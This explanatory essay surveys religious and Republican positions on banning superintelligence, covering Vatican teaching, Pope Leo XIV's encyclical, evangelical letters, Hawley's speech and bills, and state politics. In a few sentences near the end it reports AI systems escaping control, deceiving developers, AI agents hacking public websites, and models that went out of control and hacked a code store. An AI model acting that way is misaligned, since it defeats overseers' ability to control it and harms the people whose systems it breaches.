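Jews and Christians read in Genesis that God made human beings in his own image. In January 2025, two Vatican departments applied this belief to AI in *Antiqua et Nova*. They wrote that engineers call a system intelligent if it gives suitable answers, however it arrives at them. In the Catholic view, human intelligence belongs to a whole person, who has a body, learns from experience and from other people, and wants the truth even when it is of no use. The departments concluded that AI can perform tasks but cannot think.

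The belief that no computer can have the kind of intelligence that makes people resemble God does not by itself lead to a ban. A Christian who holds it could regard a superintelligence as an extremely powerful calculator that does not rival people in the way that matters most. The argument for a ban also needs the premise that such a machine would push people aside in practice, whatever its standing before God. Pope Leo XIV came close to supplying that premise in his first encyclical, a formal letter of papal teaching titled *Magnifica Humanitas* (2026), where he wrote that humanity "must never be replaced or surpassed". But he was concluding a passage on human goodness and the transhumanist wish to outgrow humanity, and he did not turn the sentence into a rule for AI laboratories.

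Paolo Benanti, the friar who signed FLI's statement, argued in *How the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence* that wisdom and moral reasoning belong to the soul, the "divine spark", and that confusing them with data processing is a "grave spiritual and ontological error". One reader commented that even if people have souls and machines do not, nobody knows what souls do, so nobody can infer from the doctrine what a machine will be unable to do. The reader was right, and the point matters for safety because a believer who is sure that machines can never be truly creative may underestimate a dangerous one. Another reader used the doctrine against Benanti, arguing that if people bear the image of a Creator, they might create moral agents of their own, and that it would be wrong to condemn those agents to servitude before finding out what they are.

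### Idolatry

Perrigo quoted a passage from the Vatican's January 2025 note that compares AI with the idols of the Bible, which have mouths but cannot speak. The Vatican said that AI might be more seductive because it can speak, or at least seems to, and that anyone who puts a human artefact in God's place commits idolatry. Christian and Jewish leaders who met in Rome that October also resolved to "refuse to idolize or worship AI, no matter its achievements".

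Idolatry depends on how people treat a thing, and hardly at all on how capable it is. People could worship one of today's chatbots or decline to worship a superintelligence. The idolatry argument is therefore about how believers should behave towards AI. It becomes an argument against building superintelligence only if the builders mean to make a god, as Miller and Beck say they do. The Vatican also called AI "a pale reflection of humanity", which poorly describes a system that outperforms everyone.

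### Work and human limits

Leo argued that people develop through work, so a wage is only part of its value. He concluded in *Magnifica Humanitas* that financial help for the poor can be necessary in an emergency but cannot be the only answer to unemployment. A rich society that employed only a few people would leave the rest in "forced inactivity", without responsibility or daily tasks. Miller had doubted that AI companies would keep paying the income for all that their executives promised, but Leo's objection would apply even if they did.

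But Leo did not ask anyone to stop automating work. He welcomed technology that takes over arduous, repetitive or dangerous tasks. He wanted companies to take verifiable steps to protect jobs and retrain workers whenever they introduce automation, and to count the quality of work among their measures of success. A Catholic could go further by citing Leo's statement that access to work for all must be a high priority. It is hard to see how a government could achieve that if machines outperformed everyone at every mental task. That would be an argument against using superintelligence widely, though, and Leo did not make it.

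Leo also objected to transhumanism, which he described as a collection of separate ideas united by a wish to transcend the human condition. Its adherents regard illness, old age and weakness mainly as defects to correct. Leo answered that humanity flourishes "not despite limitations, but often through them", because people learn compassion and generosity when they fail, fall ill or lose someone. He argued that nobody can love without risking grief, so abolishing all suffering would eventually abolish love. His political objection was that once people think of the human being as something to perfect or surpass, they find it easier to call some lives less useful and to sacrifice the weak for progress. He added that Christians also hope to become "more than human", but through God's grace.

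Leo also granted that it is right to relieve suffering, but he did not say where relief ends and contempt for human limits begins. He wrote that the key issue is the vision behind a technology rather than its use as such. This view is reasonable, but it weakens any case for a ban, because a laboratory's staff might build superintelligence to cure cancer without any contempt for human limits.

### The argument that does support a ban

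Benanti argued that only human beings have moral and legal agency, so a person must always be able to answer for what a machine does. Nobody can properly answer for a machine that is beyond human control, so he called building uncontrollable systems morally unacceptable. He concluded that developers should not proceed with superintelligence without clear public consent and a verified scientific consensus that they can do so safely.

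An atheist could accept every step of this argument, which helps explain why clergy and computer scientists could agree on one text. The argument depends little on the religious signatories' distinctive beliefs. Benanti's ban is conditional for the same reason. If engineers learned to control a superintelligence and the public wanted it, he would have to argue from the soul, idolatry or human limits to keep objecting, and those are weaker grounds for a law.

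### The evangelical letter of May 2025

On 21 May 2025, a group of evangelicals and other Christians addressed an open letter to Trump. *Christianity in the Age of AI* (2025), which the Future of Life Institute hosted and passed to journalists, called him "the AI President" and said he led the world "by Divine Providence". It also said God had placed him in office "for such a time as this", which implied a duty as well as praise. The phrase comes from the Book of Esther, in which Esther hears that she may have been made queen so that she could save her people.

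The letter's signatories wanted developers to move fast on tools for medicine and other practical uses, but rejected "autonomous smarter-than-human machines that nobody knows how to control". They thought a potentially superhuman intelligence raised profound theological questions, but did not try to answer them. They added that virtually all religious traditions warn against a world where work is no longer necessary. This is an exaggeration, since Genesis describes toil as a punishment.

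They asked Trump to convene an advisory council, or give the task to an existing body, so that people of faith, ethicists and others without a commercial motive could consider what AI should do as well as what it can do. They also hoped the government was doing everything necessary to keep AI out of the hands of "nefarious actors". They did not ask for a ban, a pause or even a new regulation. They wrote that they did not want the AI revolution to slow down, and said of the race with other countries, "There is no alternative. We must win."

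Perrigo noted that Trump had embraced the idea of a race with China to reach AGI first. If the signatories meant that race, their two demands conflicted, because AGI is very close to what they rejected. The demands were compatible if they meant a race to make the most useful tools. They did not define the race, but Johnnie Moore, one of the two organisers, gave some indication in an interview for The Christian Post's *Evangelicals urge 'AI President' Trump to launch advisory council*. He called himself "both an AI accelerationist and also an AI alarmist". He wanted America and its allies to innovate faster than anyone and "dominate this new age", and he listed uncontrollable machines among the risks, along with weapons and the disruption of office work. He also warned against repeating what he saw as a thirty-year halt to nuclear power in the United States, which he blamed on "bad, paranoid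 policy".

The phrase "that nobody knows how to control" is ambiguous too. It may describe all smarter-than-human machines, or only the uncontrollable ones, which would leave companies free to build the rest. A president who wanted to build superintelligence could have accepted the letter by promising to work out how to control it first.

### Who signed the May letter?

News reports gave different numbers of signatories because the list was growing. Perrigo, writing as the letter came out, named only its organisers, Moore and Samuel Rodriguez, president of the National Hispanic Christian Leadership Conference. The Christian Post counted about a dozen signatories at the launch, and Fox News counted 18 a week later. By January 2026, the letter's web page listed 32 names and still had a form for adding more.

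Four church leaders head the list: Moore, Rodriguez, Doug Clay of the Assemblies of God (a large Pentecostal denomination) and Tim Clinton of the American Association of Christian Counselors. The other 28 names are in alphabetical order, so the page does not show who joined when. Nine of the 32 signatories hold a post or ministry in either the Assemblies of God or Rodriguez's organisation. The rest include a retired Church of England vicar, a Latter-day Saint, a Lutheran theologian and several people who identify themselves only as Christians or fathers. "Evangelical letter" is a fair name because of its leaders, but the letter was not a statement by the evangelical churches as a whole.

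Walter Kim of the National Association of Evangelicals did not sign. The Ray Kim on the list is a different person who works on religion and diplomacy.

### Did Moore and Kim change their positions?

Moore's proposed remedy changed a lot between May and October, but his view of the danger changed less. In May he had asked for an advisory council, and in October he endorsed a prohibition with no end date. His October comment for Hardin's press release reused the central sentence of the May letter, so he was objecting to the same machines. He added that creating superintelligent machines was immoral and "completely unnecessary". If he thinks building them is wrong in itself, proof of safety would not satisfy him, and his view is stricter than the statement he signed.

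He may have reconciled the prohibition with his complaint about nuclear power through the word "unnecessary". On this view, the country lost something valuable when it stopped building reactors but would lose little by forgoing superintelligence, because narrower tools can cure the diseases. His October comment did not mention the race with China, but it was only two sentences long, so the omission is weak evidence that he had given up on winning.

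Kim never signed the May letter, so he cannot have abandoned it. His October comment was milder than Moore's, and his later public remarks were no stronger. The National Association of Evangelicals reported that he called for "principled frameworks" after the Rome meeting. It also reported that when many of the same leaders met again in Athens in 2026, he said that AI must be ethical and that "people of faith must make it so". Both remarks are compatible with the call for a ban that he signed, but someone who heard only these remarks would not guess that he supported one.

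### What the Catholic Church has said

The Holy See's approach to AI grew out of conversations with the technology industry. Benanti told AEI in July 2025 that these began with AI's effects on society rather than "what AI is in itself". They first led to a major document in 2020, the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Because its six principles were meant, he said, to be minimally acceptable to everyone, the document was unlikely to take sides on superintelligence.

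The January 2025 note discusses superintelligence in a single paragraph, which reports that some researchers hope for it while others fear that it could "eclipse the human person". The note neither forbids nor approves it. Leo succeeded Pope Francis in May and spoke about AI within days of his election. In July he told a conference in Geneva that developers and users share responsibility for the ethical use of AI, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV* (2025).

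In September 2025, participants in a Vatican-sponsored meeting, not the Church itself, called for a stop to superintelligence. Religion News Service's *Pope Leo urges 'covenant of humanity'* (2025) reported that the World Meeting on Human Fraternity, held on 12 and 13 September, included a roundtable on AI. According to a participant's account in LeggeZero's *Our Appeal for the Future of AI (and Humans)* (2025), the group met in rooms belonging to St Peter's Basilica to write a document for delivery to Pope Leo. The document, *Fraternity in the age of AI*, was an appeal from "an independent roundtable" to the Pope, global leaders and all people of good will. It said that uncontrollable systems "must be legally prohibited", and that the development of superintelligence should therefore not be allowed until there was a scientific consensus on safety and "clear and broad public consent".

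Benanti coordinated the drafting of *Our global appeal for peaceful human coexistence and shared responsibility*, and Bengio, Hinton and the historian Yuval Noah Harari were among the drafters. All four men signed FLI's statement the following month. The appeal and the statement share eleven consecutive words about scientific consensus, so one group must have seen the other's draft, or both worked from the same one. Benanti's article on how the Catholic Church thinks about superintelligence repeats much of the appeal, often closely. Much of the article is therefore the work of a committee whose members held many faiths or none, with Catholic theology added, though a reader might take it for Church doctrine.

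Benanti's article describes him as an adviser to the Vatican, while LeggeZero called him a former adviser to Pope Francis, so the phrase "the Pope's adviser" may not be accurate.

In early 2026 the International Theological Commission, a body of theologians that advises the Vatican, published *Quo Vadis, Humanitas?* on transhumanism. The document warned that AGI could have profound consequences "that risk escaping human control". William Jones of FLI quoted the passage in Compact shortly before Leo's encyclical came out. He complained that the Holy See had so far put little emphasis on catastrophic risk, and he urged Leo to help create a taboo against superintelligence like the one against human cloning. The Church had condemned cloning early, and Vatican documents, campaigns, national laws and non-binding international statements had together held back scientists and companies for two decades.

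The Church's stance on human cloning shows that it is willing to oppose a technology outright. But a court could recognise when someone had cloned a person, and few businesses depended on cloning. Nobody can say exactly when a model becomes superintelligent, and some of the world's richest companies are trying to build superintelligence.

Leo did not take Jones's advice, and he did not ask governments to prohibit superintelligence. In the encyclical's chapter on AI, he argued for legal frameworks, independent oversight, sometimes "a slower pace in adopting AI", and politics strong enough to slow things down when everything is accelerating. He understood the technical problem, writing that developers "cultivate" AI systems more than they build them and that much of how these systems work inside remains unknown. He also thought that aligning AI with human values was not enough if only a few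 people choose the values. FLI's demand for public support rests on similar reasoning, since the owners of a perfectly safe machine could still use it to impose their morality on everyone else.

Leo's best-known demand was to "disarm" AI, by which he meant freeing it from monopoly control and from the competition for military, commercial and geopolitical dominance. He added that "to disarm does not mean rejecting technology". He thought the AI race itself was the problem, so his position conflicts with the May letter, in which Moore and his co-signatories wanted America to win the race responsibly.

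Leo spoke more bluntly in the autumn of 2026, as the American argument over AI risk intensified. He had already been talking about a pause for a long time, according to Wysocki's *What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (2026). On 28 September, on the flight home from France, a reporter asked him what the United States and China should do to prevent catastrophe. Winfield's *Contradicting Trump, Pope Leo says artificial intelligence safety concerns not 'fake news'* reported that Leo wanted people to take the experts' concerns seriously and to bring politicians, AI companies and social organisations together to discuss them. He also said he was not in "panic mode" and slept at night. He criticised technology executives who wanted no guardrails at all, according to The Straits Times' *Pope Leo says concerns about AI doom are not 'fake news'* (2026).

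A month later, Pope Leo wrote that people have a responsibility to "guide, change and, when necessary, reject" applications of AI. *Pope Leo says AI 'must be disarmed' ahead of weapons talks* (Silverman, 2026) also quotes him as preferring a reliable system to one that is "exceptionally powerful but whose consequences cannot be adequately foreseen or controlled". The latter description fits superintelligence fairly well, but he was stating a preference, not calling for a ban. In the same message, he encouraged governments to move towards a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which choose and attack targets by themselves.

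The Church has asked for a ban on autonomous weapons, but its official documents on AI do not ask for one on superintelligence. Benanti and other individual Catholics have asked for that ban. The Vatican has also hosted meetings for some of them, including a July 2026 gathering of Nobel laureates who signed a declaration on AI and nuclear weapons, according to Religion Watch's *On/File* (2026).

### The joint statement in Rome

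About 40 religious leaders, scholars and technologists met in Rome in October 2025 for a summit organised by the American Security Foundation. The Christian and Jewish participants signed a joint statement on AI ethics. Christian Daily's *'AI must remain under human control,' say Christian and Jewish leaders* dates the signing to 23 October, but photographs in Deseret News (2025) show people signing on 22 October, and The Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints dates the whole meeting to 20–22 October. The later date is probably that of the announcements. If so, the participants signed on the day FLI released its own statement, whose signatories included Moore, Kim and Benanti. All three men attended the summit.

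Moore and Kim also signed the joint statement, along with the Jerusalem scholar Micah Goodman, Rabbi David Bashevkin, Gabriel Salguero of the National Latino Evangelical Coalition and Kristine Torjesen of BioLogos, an organisation that seeks to reconcile Christianity and science. The signatories called for a "collective moral red line" and wrote that nobody should build superintelligence before people agree that it is safe, that they can control it and that the wider public wants it. This resembles FLI's sentence but asks for less, because the signatories did not call for a law and required general agreement on safety rather than the scientific consensus FLI requires.

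The red line is one sentence in a much broader statement, which the signatories built around five principles for all AI: accuracy, transparency, privacy, security, and human dignity with the common good. The Deseret News report covered child abuse, addictive chatbots and bias against religion at length without mentioning superintelligence. Ryan Anderson, president of the Ethics and Public Policy Center, a conservative research institute in Washington, did not mention it either when he explained his signature in the center's *EPPC President Ryan T. Anderson and Fellow Carter Snead Sign Groundbreaking AI* (2025). He spoke of AI's potential to help people flourish. All the signatories accepted the red line, but some had probably come to Rome for other reasons.

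The table compares what religious leaders endorsed, and how each text treats competition over AI.

| Text | Who speaks | On superintelligence | On the AI race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter to Trump, May 2025 | Evangelicals and other Christians | Opposes smarter-than-human machines "that nobody knows how to control", requests an advisory council | America must win |
| Fraternity appeal, September 2025 | A roundtable addressing the Pope | Forbid it until scientists agree and the public consents | Avoid an irresponsible race |
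| Statement on Superintelligence, October 2025 | Individuals, including Moore, Kim and Benanti | Prohibit it until both conditions hold | No mention in the statement's one sentence |
| Rome joint statement, October 2025 | Christian and Jewish leaders | A moral red line until people agree it is safe, controllable and wanted | Warns that companies are racing beyond tools |
| *Magnifica Humanitas*, May 2026 | Pope Leo XIV | Humanity must never be "replaced or surpassed", with no call for prohibition | End the competition for dominance |

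### Other churches and faiths

The Latter-day Saints focused on what chatbots tell people about religion. Gerrit Gong, one of the Church's twelve apostles, told the Rome summit about a plan to test whether AI models portray faiths accurately and respectfully. Computer scientists at Brigham Young, Baylor, Notre Dame and Yeshiva universities would write the test questions, and each model would receive a grade. Tyler Deaton, who founded the American Security Foundation, expected many models to get an F. The grades could improve the models people use now, but they would not measure whether people could control a superintelligence.

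Southern Baptists took up AI earlier than most, and their public policy commission published a statement of principles in 2019. Christianity Today (2019) quoted the commission's president, Russell Moore (not the Johnnie Moore of the May letter), as saying that no issues kept him awake at night like those around technology and AI. He wanted the church to insist that people use AI in keeping with the dignity of those whom God created in his image. His argument was about how people use AI, and few people outside the field discussed superintelligence at the time.

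In October 2025, the Institute for Security and Technology announced a programme, supported by FLI, to help pastors, imams and religious educators guide their communities on AI's risks (*IST and AI and Faith launch Religious Voices and Responsible AI Initiative*, 2025). The institute later promised a curriculum for evangelicals and American Muslims by November 2026 (*Building Towards a Beneficial Future Together*). A curriculum can prepare people to form a view on superintelligence, but it doesn't commit their mosque or church to a position.

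Some groups of clergy asked for much less than a ban. In June 2025 the Logos & Sofia coalition (2025), a working group of faith leaders, urged Congress not to stop states from regulating AI. In April 2026, 20 religious leaders wrote to Congress that the decision to kill must "never be delegated to a machine" (Axios, 2026). Congress can act on either request without deciding whether superintelligence is possible.

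### Believers who want to work with the companies

Many religious critics of superintelligence also want more AI. Torjesen signed the red line but still hoped that AI would help overcome major environmental and health problems. Deaton planned for religious people to use their power as consumers "to get change out of these labs", which assumes they will keep buying the labs' products. Tim Estes, who heads an AI company, was one of the Rome participants and warned that "we will lose" without a moral compass.

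Leo sees possible allies among AI developers. He wrote in the encyclical that innovation can be a way of taking part in God's creation, and he urged developers to treat every design choice as a moral one. He presented the document in May 2026 alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic. Winfield described the joint appearance as part of an effort to engage Silicon Valley about AI's harms to people. Religious leaders and developers had some common ground on weapons. Axios reported that the 20 leaders wrote their letter after a dispute with the Pentagon in which Anthropic held to its red lines on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

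Superintelligence is a harder subject for such an alliance because Anthropic is among the companies trying to build the most capable AI. A pope who appears with one of its founders may gain influence over how the company develops its models, but he may also lend moral credibility to that work. Leo evidently thought the influence was worth the risk. A Catholic who agrees with Moore that building superintelligence is immoral in itself would find the arrangement harder to accept, since the Church does not normally advise people on how to do immoral things responsibly.

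## Which Republican politicians backed a ban, and which wanted narrower rules?

No sitting Republican governor or member of Congress appears to have called for a ban on superintelligence when FLI released its statement in October 2025 or in the year after. At least one Republican former member of Congress signed the statement. Republicans in office who wanted to restrain AI mostly asked for federal testing of the most powerful models, protection of children and workers, or for Congress to let states write their own laws. Josh Hawley, the Missouri senator who attacked transhumanism at NatCon, asked for all of these, but under his main bill a company could still build a superintelligence.

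### The former members of Congress who signed

Neither the Future of Life Institute (FLI) nor Gizmodo's *Prince Harry and Steve Bannon Join Forces Against Superintelligence Development* named the Republicans among the seven former members of Congress who signed, and FLI's press release did not mention them. Joe Crowley, the only former member FLI put near the top of the statement's front page, is a New York Democrat.

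Retired politicians risk little by signing, but a Republican still in office would have had to defend the signature to a president whose AI adviser had dismissed the text as a "Stop AI" letter.

At least one sitting Democrat signed. Mowshowitz quoted Don Beyer, a congressman from Virginia, among the signers, though Beyer's comment only asked policymakers to consider the dangers. Nobody reported that a sitting Republican had signed. FLI was advertising the political range of its list, so it would very likely have publicized the signature of a sitting Republican senator or representative. This evidence is indirect, and a little-known state legislator may have signed unnoticed.

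No prominent Republican came out in support of a ban over the next ten months. On 3 September 2026, Bernie Sanders announced a bill to ban superintelligence permanently, and Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) called him the first prominent American politician to seek an outright ban.

Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, unveiled the bill later that month with Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) presented it as the work of leading progressives. Sanders and Casar's summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, lists no Republican sponsor. The bill would forbid anyone to develop or deploy superintelligence, and would pause all advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency had rules in place. The agency would supervise the destruction of any existing superintelligence.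 Offenders would face up to 20 years in prison, and companies would face a "corporate death penalty".

A Republican who liked FLI's statement could easily dislike Sanders and Casar's bill. FLI asked for a prohibition that could be lifted, but the bill makes it permanent and creates a federal department, which few Republicans want for any purpose. The lack of Republican sponsors is therefore weak evidence of how Republicans would respond to a shorter, conditional bill, which nobody seems to have offered them.

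### The fight over the ten-year moratorium

The biggest Republican revolt over AI came months before FLI's statement and was about who could regulate it. In May 2025, House Republicans put a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI into the One Big Beautiful Bill, the budget package that contained most of Trump's domestic programme. Woolf reported in *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* that they added the ban so quietly that opposition only picked up after the House had passed the package.

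Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia congresswoman and then one of Trump's best-known supporters, voted for the package but later told reporters that she had not known about the moratorium. On X she called the moratorium a violation of state rights and wrote, "I would have voted NO if I had known this was in there." The House had passed the package by 215 votes to 214, so her vote alone could in principle have defeated it.

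Senate Republicans were using a budget procedure that needs only a simple majority, and they had enough seats to pass the moratorium without Democratic votes, so only other Republicans could stop it. Hawley was one of the first to try to block it. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, recalled Hawley's message as "we've gotta burn this proposal to the ground". Rand Paul of Kentucky and Ron Johnson of Wisconsin also broke with the party.

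Sarah Huckabee Sanders, the Republican governor of Arkansas and Trump's former press secretary, also wrote to the leaders of Congress, with 16 other governors. A U.S. House hearing record lists a letter on the bill from several Republican governors to John Thune, the Senate majority leader, and dates it to 27 June. The governors supported the rest of the package and "President Trump's vision of American AI dominance", but would not accept a provision that "takes away states' powers to protect our citizens".

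Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, heard about the moratorium only days before the US Senate voted. The Texas legislature, which meets every two years, had just adjourned after passing a law on AI and children. Paxton told Woolf that the moratorium would undo that work and that Texas could do nothing about it until the next session. She had been a teacher and school counsellor for more than 20 years, and said of her motive, "we don't beta-test on our kids". Her open letter asked the US Senate to remove the provision.

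Ted Cruz of Texas, the moratorium's strongest supporter in the Senate, tried to save it by making a deal with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. The deal would have shortened the moratorium from ten years to five and exempted some kinds of state law. Bannon and others then contacted Blackburn's office in outrage, and the deal collapsed. Blackburn changed sides and, with Maria Cantwell, a Democrat from Washington State, proposed an amendment to remove the whole moratorium from the bill. The Senate adopted the amendment by 99 votes to one in the early hours of 1 July 2025, with only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voting against it.

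Mark Beall, who lobbied against the moratorium for the AI Policy Network and later signed FLI's statement, told Woolf that "everyone sort of realised that the votes weren't there". His account suggests that the margin greatly overstates the opposition. Cruz had fought for the moratorium for weeks and still voted to remove it, and other senators who would have passed it in the full package had no reason to be on the losing side of a lopsided vote. A better measure of Republican dissent is the handful of senators who were ready to defy their leaders while the result was in doubt, which was enough to block the moratorium because the party could lose only three votes.

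### Why defending state laws is a different cause

A senator who votes to let states regulate AI has taken no position on superintelligence. The 17 governors who attacked the moratorium endorsed American dominance in AI in the same letter. Paxton wanted Texas to remain "a light touch regulation state" so that it would not hold back innovation. Greene objected on constitutional grounds that would apply equally to federal laws on subjects other than AI. All of them could oppose the moratorium and still want an American company to build superintelligence first.

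The state laws at stake mostly dealt with harms that people already suffer, such as chatbots that encourage teenagers to kill themselves. California went further than most in the autumn of 2025, when it required AI companies to disclose their safety protocols, protected whistleblowers and set up a channel for reporting serious incidents. Its legislature could obstruct the many leading laboratories in the state, but the law did not forbid them to train anything. In most other states, no one is trying to build superintelligence, so a ban would not stop anyone.

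The two causes can even conflict. A federal ban would impose one national rule on every state, which is what the governors disliked about the moratorium. A campaigner who cares only about superintelligence might reasonably give up state laws on chatbots in exchange for a strict federal law on the most powerful models.

Supporters of a ban fought the 2025 moratorium because it offered no federal rules in return, so nobody would have regulated AI development for ten years. In that vote, they were on the same side as a governor defending her state's child safety laws. Beall could not remember the technology industry suffering a comparable defeat. The result showed that Republicans would defy the industry, but it is poor evidence that they would vote for a prohibition.

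### Hawley's speech on "Americanism"

Hawley came closer than any other Republican senator to the views of the national conservatives who want superintelligence stopped. He opened his speech at NatCon on 4 September 2025 with the Epic of Gilgamesh, in which a Mesopotamian king finds a plant that restores youth and then loses it to a serpent. The king goes home mortal but still human, which Hawley took to mean that human dignity is tied to frailty. He thought technology executives were now seeking the same escape from mortality, and that many of them quietly believed AI would "reinvent human existence". In the only mention of superintelligence in his prepared text, he placed it among the steps towards a day when people live without bodies "infinitely in the cloud".

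Hawley traced the ambition to Julian Huxley, a British biologist and eugenicist who declared his belief in transhumanism in 1957. (UnHerd (2025) reported that Hawley had invoked Julian's brother Aldous, whose novel *Brave New World* satirises such a future.) Julian Huxley had written that the universe was becoming conscious of itself "in a few of us human beings", and Hawley focused on the words "a few of us". He said the American republic was founded on the worth and liberty of the common man. He argued that transhumanists want to overcome common limits and common lives, and that this means replacing common people, starting with farmers and construction workers who make their living by physical work. He also argued that AI threatens the common man's liberty by giving more power to companies that already control much of what people see and know about one another. He concluded that "Americanism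 and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist".

Hawley's argument about liberty is stronger than his argument about worth. The liberty argument depends on who owns the technology, and he could point to smartphones and social media as precedents. The argument about worth relies heavily on the views of Julian Huxley, a biologist who died in 1975, and Hawley named no living AI executive who wants to replace ordinary people because they are ordinary. He partly conceded this weakness when he said that AI was fulfilling transhumanist goals "whatever its boosters may believe", since that reasoning would make Huxley's beliefs irrelevant too.

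He also exaggerated. He said self-driving vehicles would put 3.5 million truckers and millions of other drivers out of work "near instantly", but even perfect self-driving lorries would take years to replace those already on the road. On copyright, his prepared text said that AI models had trained on enough protected works to fill the Library of Congress 22 times. On stage, he said the models had ingested "every published word in every language", according to Blaze Media's *'Transhumanist goals'*. That can't be right, since many published books have never been digitised.

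### Hawley's remedies

Hawley wanted the law to guarantee every able-bodied American meaningful work. He accepted that AI could make workers more productive but thought most jobs should be reserved for humans. He would let only humans drive cars and trucks, enter into contracts, act as legal agents or advise on critical medical treatments, according to *Hawley Decries Transhumanism as Elitists’ Contempt for Common People* (Adams, 2025). Companies would have to report each time they replaced a worker with a machine.

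He also proposed property rights in personal data, and liability for companies that use the data. He wanted to repeal Section 230, the law that shields internet companies from most lawsuits over what their users post. He called for technical standards to stop chatbots from having harmful or sexual conversations with children, and said Congress should seriously consider age checks. He wanted the government to inspect all frontier (most advanced) AI systems. He asked Congress not to revive the moratorium on state laws, because states could act while Congress was still getting organised.

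Some of these ideas would disrupt existing businesses; a rule that only humans may drive, for instance, would take robotaxis off the streets. But Hawley did not ask anyone to stop developing more capable AI. He compared AI with nuclear power, which people accept although "nobody expects to run a personal reactor in their basement". The comparison supports strict control over who may use AI and where.

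Hawley's office promoted the speech as a defence of workers, under the title *Senator Hawley Warns ‘AI Threatens the Working Man’ at NatCon5* (2025). That seems a fair description of his priorities, since he mentioned the risk of losing control of a superintelligence only in passing.

### The Hawley-Blumenthal bill

Twenty-five days after the speech, Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced a bill based on Hawley's call for inspections. Unlike the speech, the bill addressed superintelligence directly. Axios' *Exclusive: Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) treated the bill as a sign that both parties still wanted to address AI's biggest risks while the White House was warning against regulation.

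The U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* would give the Department of Energy 90 days to set up a testing programme for advanced AI, covering any system trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Developers would have to take part and hand over whatever the department needed, which could include the system's code, training data and weights (the numbers that determine how it behaves). Anyone who refused, or who released a system without complying, would pay at least $1 million a day.

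The department would test for what the bill calls adverse incidents, which include an AI system escaping human control, deceiving its developers, helping a foreign adversary to make weapons or threatening critical infrastructure. They also include "significant erosion" of civil liberties and healthy labour markets, so the bill covers Hawley's worries about workers as well as those of AI safety researchers.

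Hawley and Blumenthal defined superintelligence by three characteristics, all of which a system must have or be easy to modify to have:

- It can work autonomously for long stretches in pursuit of broad objectives.
- It can match or exceed human performance across most domains or tasks.
- It can potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly get round human control.

The second characteristic is much less demanding than FLI's definition because a system need only match people. An AGI could therefore qualify under the bill if it also had the other two characteristics. Sanders and Casar later used almost the same words about matching or exceeding "human cognitive performance and capabilities", but they did not require autonomy or self-modification, so their ban would take effect earlier than one based on Hawley's definition.

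Hawley's bill defines superintelligence but would not ban it. The department would help Congress judge whether AI systems might reach superintelligence or threaten human existence. If superintelligence seemed likely to arise, officials would draw up options for "preventing or managing" it, "including potential nationalization". Within 360 days they would also recommend a permanent system of federal oversight, covering licensing and the monitoring of AI hardware, and they would update this plan every year. Prevention would be one of the options officials could present, and Congress would have to pass another law to enact it. The programme would expire after seven years unless Congress renewed it.

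Hawley's bill requires developers to take part in the programme and supply what officials request, and the department then issues a report on the risks. The bill contains no approval step, although the libertarian magazine Reason (2025) wrote that developers would have to submit information to the department for "testing and approval". A company could receive an alarming report and release the system the next day, unless Congress or another agency stepped in. The letter that Bannon signed in May 2026 was stricter on this point, because it asked for government approval before deployment.

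Some people who want superintelligence stopped liked the bill anyway. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has warned about superintelligence for longer than almost any other organisation. Its analysis, *The Hawley-Blumenthal AI Risk Evaluation Act* (2025), says the bill has a few small problems but "looks great to me", because it would give the government the institutions and knowledge to prevent a catastrophe. This is a sensible view for someone who expects the tests to produce bad news, but a senator who expects reassuring results could also vote for the bill.

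A year later the bill still had not reached a vote. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, reported that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing Senate leaders to hold one, after AI agents hacked into public websites and staff at Anthropic and OpenAI spoke publicly about existential risk. The two senators wrote that "Industry-led evaluations are not enough." Hawley took a gentler tone with Roll Call (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He said it was good that the administration was already doing some informal testing, and that he would like to "put a little more process around it".

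### DeSantis and Florida

Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, worked with FLI, but his policies were further from a ban than that suggests. On 9 March 2026 FLI announced that he had directed state agencies to partner with it. According to FLI's summary, the partners would write a training curriculum for crisis counsellors and create a statewide form for reporting harm from AI. The form was aimed at dangerous companion apps, the chatbots that people use as friends or lovers.

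Nothing in that summary concerns superintelligence. FLI, which had launched a national campaign for AI safety rules a month earlier, gained a well-known Republican partner, and DeSantis gained expert help on a problem that worries parents. Their work on chatbots does not show that he supported a ban on superintelligence, and he does not seem to have endorsed FLI's statement.

DeSantis still wanted controls on AI after Trump wrote in September 2026 that it needed no guardrail except a strong and smart president, according to *Trump says he's the only 'guardrail' needed for AI data centers* (Turner, 2026). A month later, *DeSantis blasts Sam Altman* (Turner, 2026) reported that he had criticised Altman, of OpenAI, for suggesting that the world should accept "some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits.

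In September, Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, proposed prosecuting technology companies when people use their AI products to commit crimes, according to FOX 35 Orlando's *Florida attorney general proposes criminal penalties for AI companies* (2026). Such a law might make companies much more careful about what they release. It would do less about a superintelligence, because prosecutors can act only after a crime, and people who want a ban fear a disaster that no one would survive.

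### Republican proposals in Congress in 2026

Several House Republicans backed AI safety bills in 2026, each with a Democratic partner. The most forceful bill came from Nathaniel Moran of Texas and Ted Lieu, the California Democrat who had signed the extinction statement in 2023. They introduced it in July, after OpenAI admitted that its models had gone out of control and hacked into a major store of computer code. According to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), the bill would require developers of the most powerful systems to be able to slow, suspend or shut them down. The secretary of homeland security could order a shutdown if a system could cause catastrophic harm.

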